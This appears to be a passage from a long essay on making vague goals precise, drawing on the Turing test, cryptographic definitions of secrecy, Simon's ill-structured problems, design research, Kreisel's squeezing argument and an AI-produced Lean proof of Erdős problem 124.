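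Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute games in which interrogators talked to a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Someone who agrees with Block can accept this result and still deny that the model thinks. Turing's 1936 definition of an effective procedure has shown no comparable mismatch with the intuitive idea, because nobody has found an effective procedure that his machines cannot carry out.

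Minsky complained in his 1958 paper that people who judge machines by comparing them with human performance evade the task of specifying concisely what behaviour they want. In one of Turing's own examples, an imaginary player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. To pass as human, a machine may have to be slow and make mistakes, though hardly anyone wants those from a computer. The interrogator can recognise a success, but the test doesn't give the programmer a list of the abilities that matter. Relying on an interrogator also doesn't meet McCarthy's definition, which requires a mechanical test.

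### Making secrecy precise

Cryptographers have had to define secrecy precisely, because a bad definition can lead people to trust a bad cipher. The goal is easy to state informally. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, or ciphertext, which he can decrypt with a secret key, but an eavesdropper who intercepts it should learn nothing from it.

A cipher can meet the criterion that an eavesdropper cannot find the key and still fail to keep messages secret. Suppose a cipher chooses a long random key, ignores it, and sends the message unchanged. The ciphertext contains no information about the key, so the eavesdropper can do no better than guess it, but everybody can read the message.

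A better criterion is that the eavesdropper cannot recover the message. But a cipher could meet this by hiding only the second half of each message. If the message is "We will sell the company on Friday for 40 million", the eavesdropper may learn about the sale without learning the price.

We could instead require that the eavesdropper cannot determine any single character. Suppose the messages are five-digit salaries and a cipher reveals only whether a salary is at least 50,000. This leaves at least four possibilities for the first digit and ten for each of the others. The cipher meets the requirement, although an employer might want to keep secret whether a salary is at least 50,000.

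Leaks of this kind occurred in real schemes. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman proposed a way of playing poker without physical cards, in which each card is a number. A player encrypts a card by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a public prime number. If the prime is 11, the secret power can be 3, 7 or 9. Card 4 then becomes 9, 5 or 3, and card 2 becomes 8, 7 or 6. The numbers 9, 5 and 3 are the remainders of 3², 4² and 5², but no square leaves a remainder of 8, 7 or 6. An opponent who sees a 5 therefore knows that it isn't card 2. With a large prime, finding the secret power is impractical, but checking whether a number is the remainder of a square is still quick. Goldwasser and Micali recall in *Probabilistic Encryption* that Richard Lipton had pointed out this leak of one bit of information about the cards.

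In a 1984 paper, Goldwasser and Micali redefined security as a comparison, instead of listing facts that a cipher must hide. Their requirement, semantic security, is roughly that an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext can learn hardly anything about the message that they could not have learned without it. The comparison is necessary because an eavesdropper often knows something already. If Alice only ever writes "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper can guess correctly half the time with any cipher.

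The definition also limits the eavesdropper to calculations whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. Without this limit, the eavesdropper could break any cipher with a short key by trying all the keys. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that secrecy against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power requires a key at least as long as the messages it protects.

### The indistinguishability game

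Semantic security is awkward to use in proofs, because it covers every property that a message might have. Cryptographers therefore usually work with an equivalent definition in the form of a game. In its version for public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. The game is between an adversary and a challenger, who follows the rules honestly:

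1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger picks b = 0 or b = 1 by tossing a fair coin, encrypts m_b, and gives the adversary the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it contains. Call the guess b′.

An adversary who ignores the ciphertext wins half the time. The adversary's advantage measures how far its success differs from this:

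Advantage = | Pr[b′ = b] − ½ |

Pr[b′ = b] is the probability that the adversary guesses correctly. An adversary who is always right has an advantage of ½, and one who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. The cipher is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible, meaning that the advantage eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

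All the bad ciphers above fail. If the cipher sends messages unchanged, the adversary reads the ciphertext. If it reveals the first half, the adversary chooses two messages that begin differently. If it reveals whether a salary is at least 50,000, the adversary chooses salaries of 40,000 and 60,000. The same strategy works for any property an eavesdropper can detect. Stony Brook University's *Semantic Security* describes the theorem behind this. If a cipher passes the game, nobody can efficiently estimate any property of the message from the ciphertext, except properties that are nearly always the same and so can be predicted without it.

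The game also rules out a whole class of ciphers that may look safe. A deterministic cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. The adversary can encrypt m₀ with the public key and compare the result with the challenger's ciphertext. If they match, b is 0, and otherwise it is 1, so the advantage is ½. The attack works however hard the cipher is to invert. A clinic that sent test results as "positive" or "negative" would be exposed to it in practice. (When there is no public key, the usual game lets the adversary ask for encryptions of chosen messages, and the same attack works.)

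A secure cipher must therefore use randomness, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali built such a cipher from the property that had leaked in the poker scheme, whether a number is a square. When the divisor is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a quick way to recognise squares in general without knowing the primes. The cipher encrypts each bit separately, turning a 0 into a random square and a 1 into a random non-square of the kind that is hard to tell from a square.

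Suppose the published numbers are 77, which is 7 × 11, and 6, which is a suitable non-square. To encrypt 0, Alice picks a random number, squares it and takes the remainder after division by 77. To encrypt 1, she multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. The random numbers 2, 3 and 5 give 4, 9 and 25 as ciphertexts for 0, and 24, 54 and 73 as ciphertexts for 1. Bob knows the factor 7, so he divides the ciphertext by 7. The remainder is 1, 2 or 4 if the bit was 0, and 3, 5 or 6 if it was 1. In practice the primes have hundreds of digits, and a single encrypted bit takes up as much space as their product.

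### A criterion that only a proof can meet

Experiments can't establish that a cipher meets this criterion, because they can only show that particular adversaries fail, and the definition covers all efficient adversaries, including programs that nobody has written. Goldwasser and Micali therefore gave a proof, on the assumption that it is hard to tell the squares from the chosen non-squares without the factors.

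For one-bit messages, the proof is almost immediate, because winning the game means telling a square from such a non-square. For longer messages, the proof changes m₀ into m₁ one bit at a time. If the messages differ in k bits and the adversary has an advantage of a, then for at least one of these changes it can tell the encryptions before and after apart with an advantage of at least a/k. Someone could then use the adversary to recognise squares, contradicting the assumption that this is hard.

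Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the assumption on which the cipher's security depends. If P equals NP, the assumption is false, because factoring is then easy and anyone who knows the factors can recognise squares as Bob does. A computer can still check the proof that security follows from the assumption, if someone writes it out in full. Finding a cipher together with such a proof is therefore a well-defined problem in McCarthy's sense, although no test run can confirm that a given cipher is secure.

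The game also leaves out things that matter to someone who wants to keep a secret. Its two messages have equal length because most ciphers reveal a message's approximate length, which alone can sometimes give away its content. The adversary only eavesdrops, whereas a real attacker may alter ciphertexts. In the example above, an attacker can change Alice's message without learning it by multiplying the ciphertext 24 by 6 and taking the remainder after division by 77. The result is 67, which Bob decrypts as 0 instead of 1. Cryptographers later added games in which the adversary can also have other ciphertexts decrypted.

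A more basic criticism is that the adversary in the definition sees only ciphertexts, while a real attacker can also measure a computer's running time, electricity use and noise. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed how an attacker could work out secret keys from how long certain operations take, since the time depends on the key. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer reported extracting full keys from laptops by recording the sounds of their electronic components during decryption. Such attacks show that a cipher can satisfy the definition while a device that runs it leaks the secret. They do not refute the proofs, which assume an adversary without access to these measurements. In 2004 Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a model of security that includes physical leaks.

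### Repair by counterexample

The search for a definition of secrecy suggests a general method of proposing a definition, looking for a case it gets wrong, repairing the definition, and repeating. Socrates rejected Meno's definition of virtue in a similar way, but cryptographers went on to produce definitions that others could use. People can look for counterexamples without already having a definition. For example, they can recognise that a cipher that sends messages unchanged keeps nothing secret.

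The indistinguishability game repairs the definition better than an added rule would, because it lets the adversary choose the messages. This builds part of the search for counterexamples into the definition, so it also covers leaks that its designers did not think of, as long as they show up in the ciphertext. Suppose the repair had instead kept the criterion that the key cannot be found and added that the ciphertext must differ from the message. A cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet would pass, and another rule would be needed.

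A definition can be right even if it gives a surprising result. When zoologists' new concept of fish excluded whales, they kept the concept and stopped calling whales fish. But accepting the cipher that sends messages unchanged as secret would defeat the purpose of defining secrecy. Carnap's requirements explain the difference, because they allow an exception if it makes the concept more useful for its purpose. Someone therefore has to know the purpose before deciding whether to change the definition or the old judgement.

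Counterexamples can also show that a criterion is too strict. A hospital may want to search an encrypted database for a patient's number, which is easy if the cipher is deterministic, meaning that equal numbers always have equal ciphertexts. Every deterministic cipher fails the game's test. That result is correct when an attacker can list the possible messages, but some deterministic ciphers can protect messages that are very hard to guess. Researchers have written weaker definitions for these ciphers, so "secret" now has several exact replacements for different uses. This fits Carnap's view that one concept can have more than one good explication.

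People using this method can't tell when they are finished. Definitions of encryption seemed adequate until someone asked whether an attacker could learn partial information, alter ciphertexts or exploit the noise a laptop makes. But each revised definition gave others something to build on, and people can use a definition while they look for its next flaw, though sometimes the goal itself changes in the meantime.

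### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (November 2013) recommends turning vague questions into exact ones as a research strategy. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI. His main example is causation. Philosophers spent centuries asking how we can learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes this way in seconds.

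For example, suppose that rain and sprinkler use are unrelated, but each is related to whether the grass is wet. If wet grass caused both, or if one caused the other through its effect on the grass, rain and sprinkler use would normally be related. The remaining explanation is that both make the grass wet. This reasoning assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables and that no effects happen to cancel out exactly. Pearl's mathematics makes such assumptions explicit, which helps people judge when to trust the conclusion.

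Muehlhauser wanted to treat the design of a safe and beneficial AI in the same way. The overall goal was vague. It included preventing suffering, allowing for moral progress and remaining beneficial while the AI rewrites its own program. He thought researchers could break off pieces of this goal and make them more mathematical. One piece came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued that two equally rational players should cooperate because each can expect the other to reason alike. Researchers turned this into a mathematical problem about programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate.

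He described other researchers' toy versions of the problem of an AI that modifies itself as a way of gaining insight rather than as solutions, and he did not claim that an exact version always solves the original problem. He also warned that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out".

His example of such an omission is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. Muehlhauser thought it did not quite solve the problem of learning from experience, although some sophisticated thinkers had said it did. One gap is that the method considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, but no computer can carry out the method itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains the predictor.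 Any real predictor is part of the world it predicts.

Causation is a strong example of what the strategy can achieve, but Muehlhauser chose it after it had succeeded, so it provides little evidence of how often such attempts work or how long they take. He thought time was limited and borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline", because a philosophical mistake in the first self-improving AI could be fatal. By January 2024, MIRI had prioritized policy and public communication because it had concluded that research on aligning AI was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

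## Can the problem be fully defined before the work begins?

Cryptographers kept revising their definition of secrecy while others were already using it, so people evidently don't have to finish defining a problem before they start to solve it. Herbert Simon thought that they hardly ever do. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, compared the term "ill-structured" to "UFO", because both say only what a thing is not. He therefore began with well-structured problems and listed the conditions that people had at various times required of them:

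1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every situation it may reach or consider on the way. Simon called such a representation a problem space.
3. The solver can represent the moves from one situation to another, including moves that it may consider but not make.
4. The solver can also represent any knowledge about the problem that it may acquire.
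5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem requires only a criterion for testing solutions, and the test may take longer than the age of the universe. Simon's conditions exclude such a test by requiring a practicable amount of computation, so whether a problem is well-structured depends on the solver's computing power and patience. Finding the shortest round trip through ten addresses from a table of distances is well-structured for a computer that can measure all 1,814,400 trips, but not for a dispatcher with a pencil. If the goal is a quick trip through real traffic, no table is completely accurate.

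### Theorem proving and chess

Even proving a theorem in formal logic may not be a fully defined problem. Exact rules determine which lines may follow from which, and a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. But a mathematician looking for a proof doesn't stay within these rules. She may work backwards from statements that nobody has proved, reason about the logical system from outside, or borrow the plan of a similar proof. Simon pointed out that if solvers may bring in such resources whenever they think of them, nobody can say in advance what the problem space contains.

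A puzzle that McCarthy proposed in 1964 as a hard case for theorem-proving programs illustrates this. A chessboard is missing two opposite corners, and the goal is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. There are far too many arrangements to try by hand. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover them all. The rules for placing dominoes don't mention colours, and a solver limited to placements would never find this proof.

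Changing only the description of a puzzle can make it much harder or easier to solve. Hayes (1990) reports in *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* that he, Kenneth Kotovsky and Simon found one version of a problem to be 16 times as hard as another with the same underlying structure.

In chess, the difficulty also affects the criterion for choosing a move. The best move is well-defined in principle, but nobody can calculate it in most positions, so a program maximises an approximate score instead. Chess programs played modestly in 1973 and now beat every human, but they still rely on estimates except in positions with very few pieces. The score is only a prediction of what will happen. When the opponent replies unexpectedly, the player faces a new problem and can't take back the last move. Simon therefore called chess well-structured in the small, while the player considers one move, but ill-structured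 in the large, over a whole game.

Simon concluded from these two examples that the problems the world presents to us are ill-structured problems, or ISPs. He thought it not much of an exaggeration to say that there is no other kind, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers".

Minsky remarked that formulating a problem can take most of the effort, and Simon agreed that much of the effort goes there. But Simon rejected the stronger claim that all the real problem solving happens before the problem is well-structured. If that were true, someone solving a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one difficult, since the same formulation would work for the rest.

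Simon's conclusion conflates limits on what a problem solver can list or calculate with the lack of a fixed criterion for success. The theorem prover and the chess player have only the first problem. The theorem prover can't list everything it may consider, but its criterion for success is exact and stays the same throughout. The chess player's criterion for winning, checkmate, is also exact and fixed, and the player needs a substitute only because checkmate is usually too far away to calculate.

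### The architect and the fugue

An architect designing a house does make such discoveries. The client states some needs and a budget, but these are far from a criterion for judging whether a house is good. No one can list all the options in advance either, because the architect may at some point consider a geodesic dome, or walls made of camel hide or ice. Models and drawings also predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, for example, which he presumably didn't intend.

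Simon's account of how architects cope is based on work by the psychologist Walter Reitman, who had recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue. At the start, almost the only requirement was that the result be a fugue. Each step then added further requirements. A fugue needs an exposition, a development and a conclusion, and an exposition needs thematic material. Similarly, a house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating.

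When the architect gets to the heating, he or she recalls a test or looks one up in a handbook. The system must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, a difference of 75 degrees. Suppose the house has 2,000 square feet of outer surface and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for each degree of difference. The loss is 2,000 × 0.1 × 75, or 15,000 BTU per hour, so a furnace that supplies 20,000 BTU per hour is large enough. While working on the heating, the architect has a well-structured problem. A solver works on one such problem at a time, but keeps recalling new requirements, tests and options as the design makes them relevant, and these may interrupt the work.

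Simon argued that even with all the requirements collected first, a solver that can attend to only a few things at once would still have to find the relevant one at the right moment. To an observer, its problem would still seem to keep changing. This is a good argument about how a solver must work, but the solver can still use a list of requirements to check the finished design.

Such a check would help with a problem Simon named, in which the architect satisfies a requirement early on and later breaks it without noticing. Suppose the architect improves the view by replacing 400 square feet of wall with glass that loses 0.5 BTU instead of 0.1. The loss rises by 400 × 0.4 × 75, or 12,000 BTU per hour, to 27,000, and the furnace is now too small. If nobody repeats the heating calculation, the design will pass every test the architect remembers at the end. Other requirements may never come to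 mind, and a list can't help with those.

Architects reduce this danger by dividing the work into parts that are as independent as possible and by making general decisions early. The order of their work also affects the result, since a designer who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

Large organisations take more elaborate precautions. Simon quoted a 1923 description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords outlined the speed, guns and armour they wanted. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes, signals and navigation then added their requirements, until some fourteen departments had contributed. The requirements usually then turned out to conflict, so the departments met to agree on the compromises that would harm the ship least. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, but the process as a whole met none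 of the six conditions.

Simon concluded that AI would not need fundamentally new methods for ill-structured problems. Existing programs could already search a problem space, but they mostly lacked a very large memory that could keep changing the space as they worked.

### Wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that public policy problems are "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, unlike "tame" problems such as those of mathematics and chess. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. For example, someone who attributes poverty to a lack of skills has already begun to propose training, while someone who attributes it to a lack of jobs will look to the economy. Planners therefore can't state the problem neutrally before looking for solutions, because each statement of it already suggests what to do.

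A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. Planners can't establish that the work is complete, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. There is no final test of a solution either. The effects of a motorway continue for decades, and a later effect may always outweigh the benefits counted so far. Planners also can't build a motorway as an experiment, since removing it would not restore the neighbourhood.

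Much of this is compatible with Simon's account. His architect also starts without a definitive formulation and develops the problem along with the house. Problems outside public policy can also lack a stopping rule. The dispatcher who can compare routes but can't say when one is good enough also stops when time runs out. The disagreement over chess, which Rittel and Webber classed as tame and Simon thought ill-structured over a whole game, is largely about terminology. Rittel and Webber meant that chess has clear rules and a clear result, which Simon didn't dispute.

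Rittel and Webber disagree with Simon about where the missing criteria come from. In Simon's examples, the information exists in someone's memory, in a handbook or in the world, and the solver has to retrieve it at the right time. Rittel and Webber argued that in a society whose members hold different values, there is no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. A resident who will lose her home to the motorway and a commuter who will save ten minutes a day may know the same facts and still want different things, so retrieving more information won't give them a criterion they both accept.

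In Simon's battleship example, the fourteen departments also wanted incompatible things, but they worked for one navy, and a Board had the authority to approve the result. Simon takes this arrangement for granted. A government can likewise decide to build a motorway, but its decision doesn't show that the resident was wrong about what would count as a good outcome. Simon could therefore be right that a machine needs no new kind of process to work on such problems, and Rittel and Webber could also be right that the process won't determine whose criterion it should use. Even a couple commissioning a house may disagree about what would count as a good outcome.

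### Artists and industrial designers

Simon's account of the architect was largely an informed guess about how people work. Psychologists and design researchers have recorded small numbers of artists and designers at work.

In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked 31 students at an art school in Chicago to pick objects from a set of 27, arrange them and draw a still life within an hour. Sawyer describes the results in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. About half of the students quickly chose an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour drawing. The others handled the objects, rearranged them and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Art critics judged these explorers' drawings more original and attractive. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that the explorers had been far more successful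 as artists. Of the 11 students who had explored least, eight had given up art.

These findings don't show that exploring caused the success, although Sawyer, a former student of Csikszentmihalyi, calls them decisive. The researchers didn't assign students to explore or to settle early, so those who kept rearranging grapes for 50 minutes may have cared more about art. This explanation is plausible because Hayes's review found that all the traits known to distinguish creative people were motivational, such as devotion to work. The students also had no client, so unlike someone working towards another person's goal, they could decide for themselves what the drawing should achieve.

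In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers to design a litter system for a new Dutch train, working for an imaginary client. The designers had five to twenty years of experience, and each had two and a half hours for the task. They thought aloud as they worked and could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials or passengers' views. Five design teachers then scored the results from 1 to 10.

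None of the designers treated the assignment as fixed. After 26 minutes, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He learned that the train's toilets already worked this way, was shocked, and decided to change them too. He began designing a container to suck in and compress all the litter, and asked to consult the railway about his new interpretation of the task. His design scored highest for creativity, at 7.6. Another designer noticed after 20 minutes that the brief said "litter system", and expanded his task from the bin to include emptying it. He later went back to the existing method of emptying, and dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because time was short. His design scored highest overall, at 7.0.

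All nine designers also decided to collect newspapers separately. They had read in various places that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, that cleaners disliked collecting them, and that the railway was thinking about recycling. Once they saw newspapers as the main difficulty, keeping them out of the bins was an obvious solution. This is what Rittel and Webber meant by a formulation that contains a view of the solution, though nobody would call this litter bin problem wicked. Every designer thought the idea was original, although 21 students with the same assignment had also had it. Simon would have expected them to share the idea, since similar information brings similar ideas to mind.

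Dorst and Cross concluded that designers develop the problem and the solution together, a process that they and others call co-evolution. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that this happens in professional teams as well as among people working alone in a laboratory. In the team it studied, co-evolution occurred regularly, often when members expressed uncertainty. Ball and Christensen (2019) review the research in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition* and find good evidence for co-evolution.

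This may not be the best way for designers to work. In *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, Kruger and Cross (2006) reanalysed the same nine sessions. They classified three designers as problem-driven for concentrating on defining the problem, and three as solution-driven for concentrating on generating solutions. The other three relied mainly on prior knowledge or on gathering information. Kruger and Cross thought the problem-driven designers tended to achieve the best balance of quality and creativity.

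The groups are too small to support much of a conclusion. The problem-driven designers had overall scores of 3.8, 7.0 and 4.8, an average of 5.2, and the solution-driven designers had 6.6, 3.8 and 3.4, an average of 4.6. Without the designer who scored 7.0, the problem-driven average would be 4.3, below the solution-driven average. The two best designs came from different groups. To find out whether redefining the task helps, researchers would have to ask some designers to keep to the original brief and compare the results.

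### Design tasks and puzzles

Simon saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, looked for one by comparing how people solve puzzles with how they design. In one puzzle, solvers had to replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a digit, given that D is 5, to make the sum correct. The answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, can be checked with one addition. One of the design tasks was an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, and the brief didn't determine when the design was finished. The designers decided this themselves, based on experience, professional standards and what they thought the client expected.

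Goel collected twelve recordings of expert designers and took four recordings of puzzle solvers from a book by Newell and Simon. He reported detailed results for three designers and two puzzle solvers. Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions but only 1.3% in the design sessions. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, such as the roof, the doors and the flow of visitors, and considered 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them, or about 7%. One puzzle solver, whose sum had only six columns, made 6 of the 30 possible connections between them, or 20%.

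Goel attributed the difference to the kind of rules involved. Someone who gives two letters the same digit has stopped doing the puzzle, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one is still doing an architect's job. The designers often tried to change the assignment to suit what they already knew. They could also choose which connections to ignore, which makes large tasks manageable but allows the kind of oversight Simon described.

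Five people are too few to establish how designers in general differ from puzzle solvers. The designers were also professionals who worked for two or three hours, while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates, so some of the difference may come from expertise or the length of the task. Still, the contrast in deduction is probably real, because it is so large and is what one would expect from the rules.

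But it doesn't refute Simon. Goel admitted that the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart at the level of individual situations and moves, where Simon claimed they were the same. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) reviewed more than forty years of research and reached a similar compromise, that the same principles apply to all problems but apply differently as problems become less structured.

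### Before each step, or before all the work?

The advice to define a problem before automating it can mean that a machine needs a criterion before each search it runs alone, or that someone must make the whole goal precise before any work begins. Simon's architect needs to know the required temperature before a computer can choose a furnace, but doesn't need to know the colour of the front door by then. Minsky spoke of technical questions in the plural, and one can read him as allowing the solver to settle them one at a time.

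The evidence from designers counts against the stronger demand but not the weaker one. Competent people regularly start with an incomplete problem and learn some of what they need to know only by looking at a partial solution. But the designers judged each partial solution themselves as they worked, and an automated search without them needs another way to select which results to keep.

How much people have to define in advance depends on how much the machine does before anyone can revise the criterion. If a computer finds a delivery route in milliseconds and the dispatcher sees that the van will reach the pharmacy after closing time, the dispatcher can add a deadline and run the search again. The computation for the months-long walk round the Korean bars took far longer, so if the mathematicians had wanted a plan that somebody could follow, it would have been better to include time for sleep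 from the start. When a machine does the whole job without stopping, the criterion for its next step has to be a criterion for the entire goal.

Irreversible mistakes have a similar effect. An architect who thinks of a requirement late can redraw the plan, but once a city has built a motorway, a late requirement may be impossible to meet. Having the whole criterion in advance would be most useful in such cases, but if Rittel and Webber are right, people often can't agree on one.

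## How can one tell whether the precise problem matches the goal?

Even when people agree on a criterion, it may accept the wrong solutions. The routes that the criterion accepts usually overlap with the routes that would serve the dispatcher's goal, but the two sets are not the same. Routes that it accepts but that don't serve the goal are false acceptances, and routes that it rejects but that would serve the goal are false rejections.

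Suppose a computer proposes 1,000 routes, and 50 of them would serve the goal. The criterion "under 100 km" accepts 60 routes, including 40 of the 50 good ones. It therefore makes 20 false acceptances and 10 false rejections. Its verdict is right for 970 of the 1,000 routes, which sounds excellent, but a third of the routes that it accepts are bad and it loses a fifth of the good ones. (A search that looks specifically for accepted routes can make these proportions much worse.)

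Lowering the limit to 90 km would remove some false acceptances but add more false rejections, and raising it would do the opposite. By contrast, adding the pharmacy's closing time as a condition would remove bad routes without losing any good ones, if every good route reaches the pharmacy before it closes.

False acceptances are easier to notice than false rejections. The pharmacist will complain if a van arrives too late, but won't know about a good route that the computer threw away. To find false rejections, someone has to go through the discarded candidates.

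### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a solution meets the criterion, from validation, which means checking whether the criterion fits the goal. For example, adding up the legs of a route verifies that it is under 100 km, while validation requires finding out whether the office should want routes under 100 km.

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a program's specification as a firewall between two concerns. These were the correctness problem of how to build a program that meets the specification, and the pleasantness problem of whether we would want such a program. He thought mathematical reasoning was the right tool for correctness, while pleasantness called for psychology and experiment.

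The firewall lets a programmer prove that a program is correct without settling what its users want. So the proof provides no evidence about what they want, just as the proof about the Korean bars provides no evidence that the walking times in its table are right.

We can't prove that a criterion fits an intuitive goal, because the proof would need an exact statement of the goal. That statement would be a second criterion, and we could ask whether it fits the goal too. For example, cryptographers have proved that semantic security and the indistinguishability game are equivalent. Both are exact definitions, so the proof doesn't show that either of them is what Alice wants when she asks for secrecy.

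### Squeezing an informal concept

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel found a partial exception. It concerns validity in first-order logic, which Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure to detect. Informally, a formula is valid if it is true whatever things it is about and whatever its predicates mean. For example, "If everything is red, then nothing fails to be red" remains true if we replace "red" with "even" and talk about numbers.

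Logicians usually replace the intuitive idea of truth under every interpretation with an exact concept that covers only interpretations whose objects form a set, in the sense of set theory. All the sets together do not form a set, so the exact concept leaves out the interpretation in which a formula is about all sets. Perhaps some formula is true under every interpretation that the exact concept covers, but false of the sets as a whole.

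Kreisel showed that there is no such formula by placing the informal concept between two exact ones:

1. If we can derive a formula from the usual axioms by the usual rules, it is valid. The axioms are true under every interpretation, and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood.
2. If a formula is valid, it is true under every interpretation whose objects form a set, because these are some of the interpretations.
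3. If a formula is true under every interpretation whose objects form a set, we can derive it. This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, from 1929.

In terms of sets of formulas, with ⊆ for "is contained in":

derivable ⊆ valid ⊆ true under every set-sized interpretation ⊆ derivable.

The chain of inclusions starts and ends with the same set, so all three sets contain the same formulas. The exact concept therefore has no false acceptances or false rejections, even though nobody has defined the informal concept.

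The third step is a theorem, but the first two rely on judgements about an informal concept. These judgements are very modest. To accept the second step, one only has to agree that whatever holds for all interpretations holds for some of them.

The philosopher Peter Smith objected in 2011 that Kreisel's argument works only because the informal concept it starts from is already quite refined. In everyday speech, "Tom is unmarried" follows from "Tom is a bachelor", but the inference isn't valid in Kreisel's sense because it fails if we reinterpret "bachelor" to mean "plumber". The argument shows that logicians have captured truth under every interpretation, which may not be what most people mean by "follows from".

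A squeeze also needs something like Gödel's theorem to close the gap between the two exact concepts, and most goals have nothing like it. Suppose everyone in the dispatcher's office agrees that any route under 80 km that reaches the pharmacy on time is good, and that no route over 130 km is. These judgements don't settle whether the remaining routes are good, but the office can still automatically accept the first kind of route and reject the second, so a person only needs to look at the rest.

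### Erdős problem 124

Even mathematicians, who state their problems exactly, sometimes write down a different problem from the one they mean.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, some of the problems were ambiguous or unclear, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Other people have translated hundreds of them into Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Once a statement is in Lean, a computer can check every step of a proposed proof.

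In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, on Erdős problem 124. Within hours it produced a proof that passed Lean's checks, and news spread that an AI had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked that, before everyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems confirm that the Lean statement was right and someone make sure that the solution wasn't already in the literature. He also noted that the proof was very short.

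The problem starts with some whole numbers from 3 upwards as bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The values of 1/(d − 1) for each base d must add up to at least 1. Here they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. Can we write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once?

In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include d⁰, which is 1 for every base. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers in order of size are

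1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, ...

The three 1s make every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to every number up to 6, the 4 extends it to 10, the 7 to 17, and the 9 to 26. The range has no gaps as long as each new number is at most one more than the total of those before it, a rule known as Brown's criterion.

To see that the rule always holds, let x be the next number on the list. For each base d, the powers already on the list add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the first power of d that isn't there yet. Since x is the next number, dᵐ is at least x. The total T of everything on the list so far therefore satisfies

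T ≥ (x − 1) × (the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases) ≥ x − 1.

So x is at most T + 1, as the rule requires, and this solves the problem.

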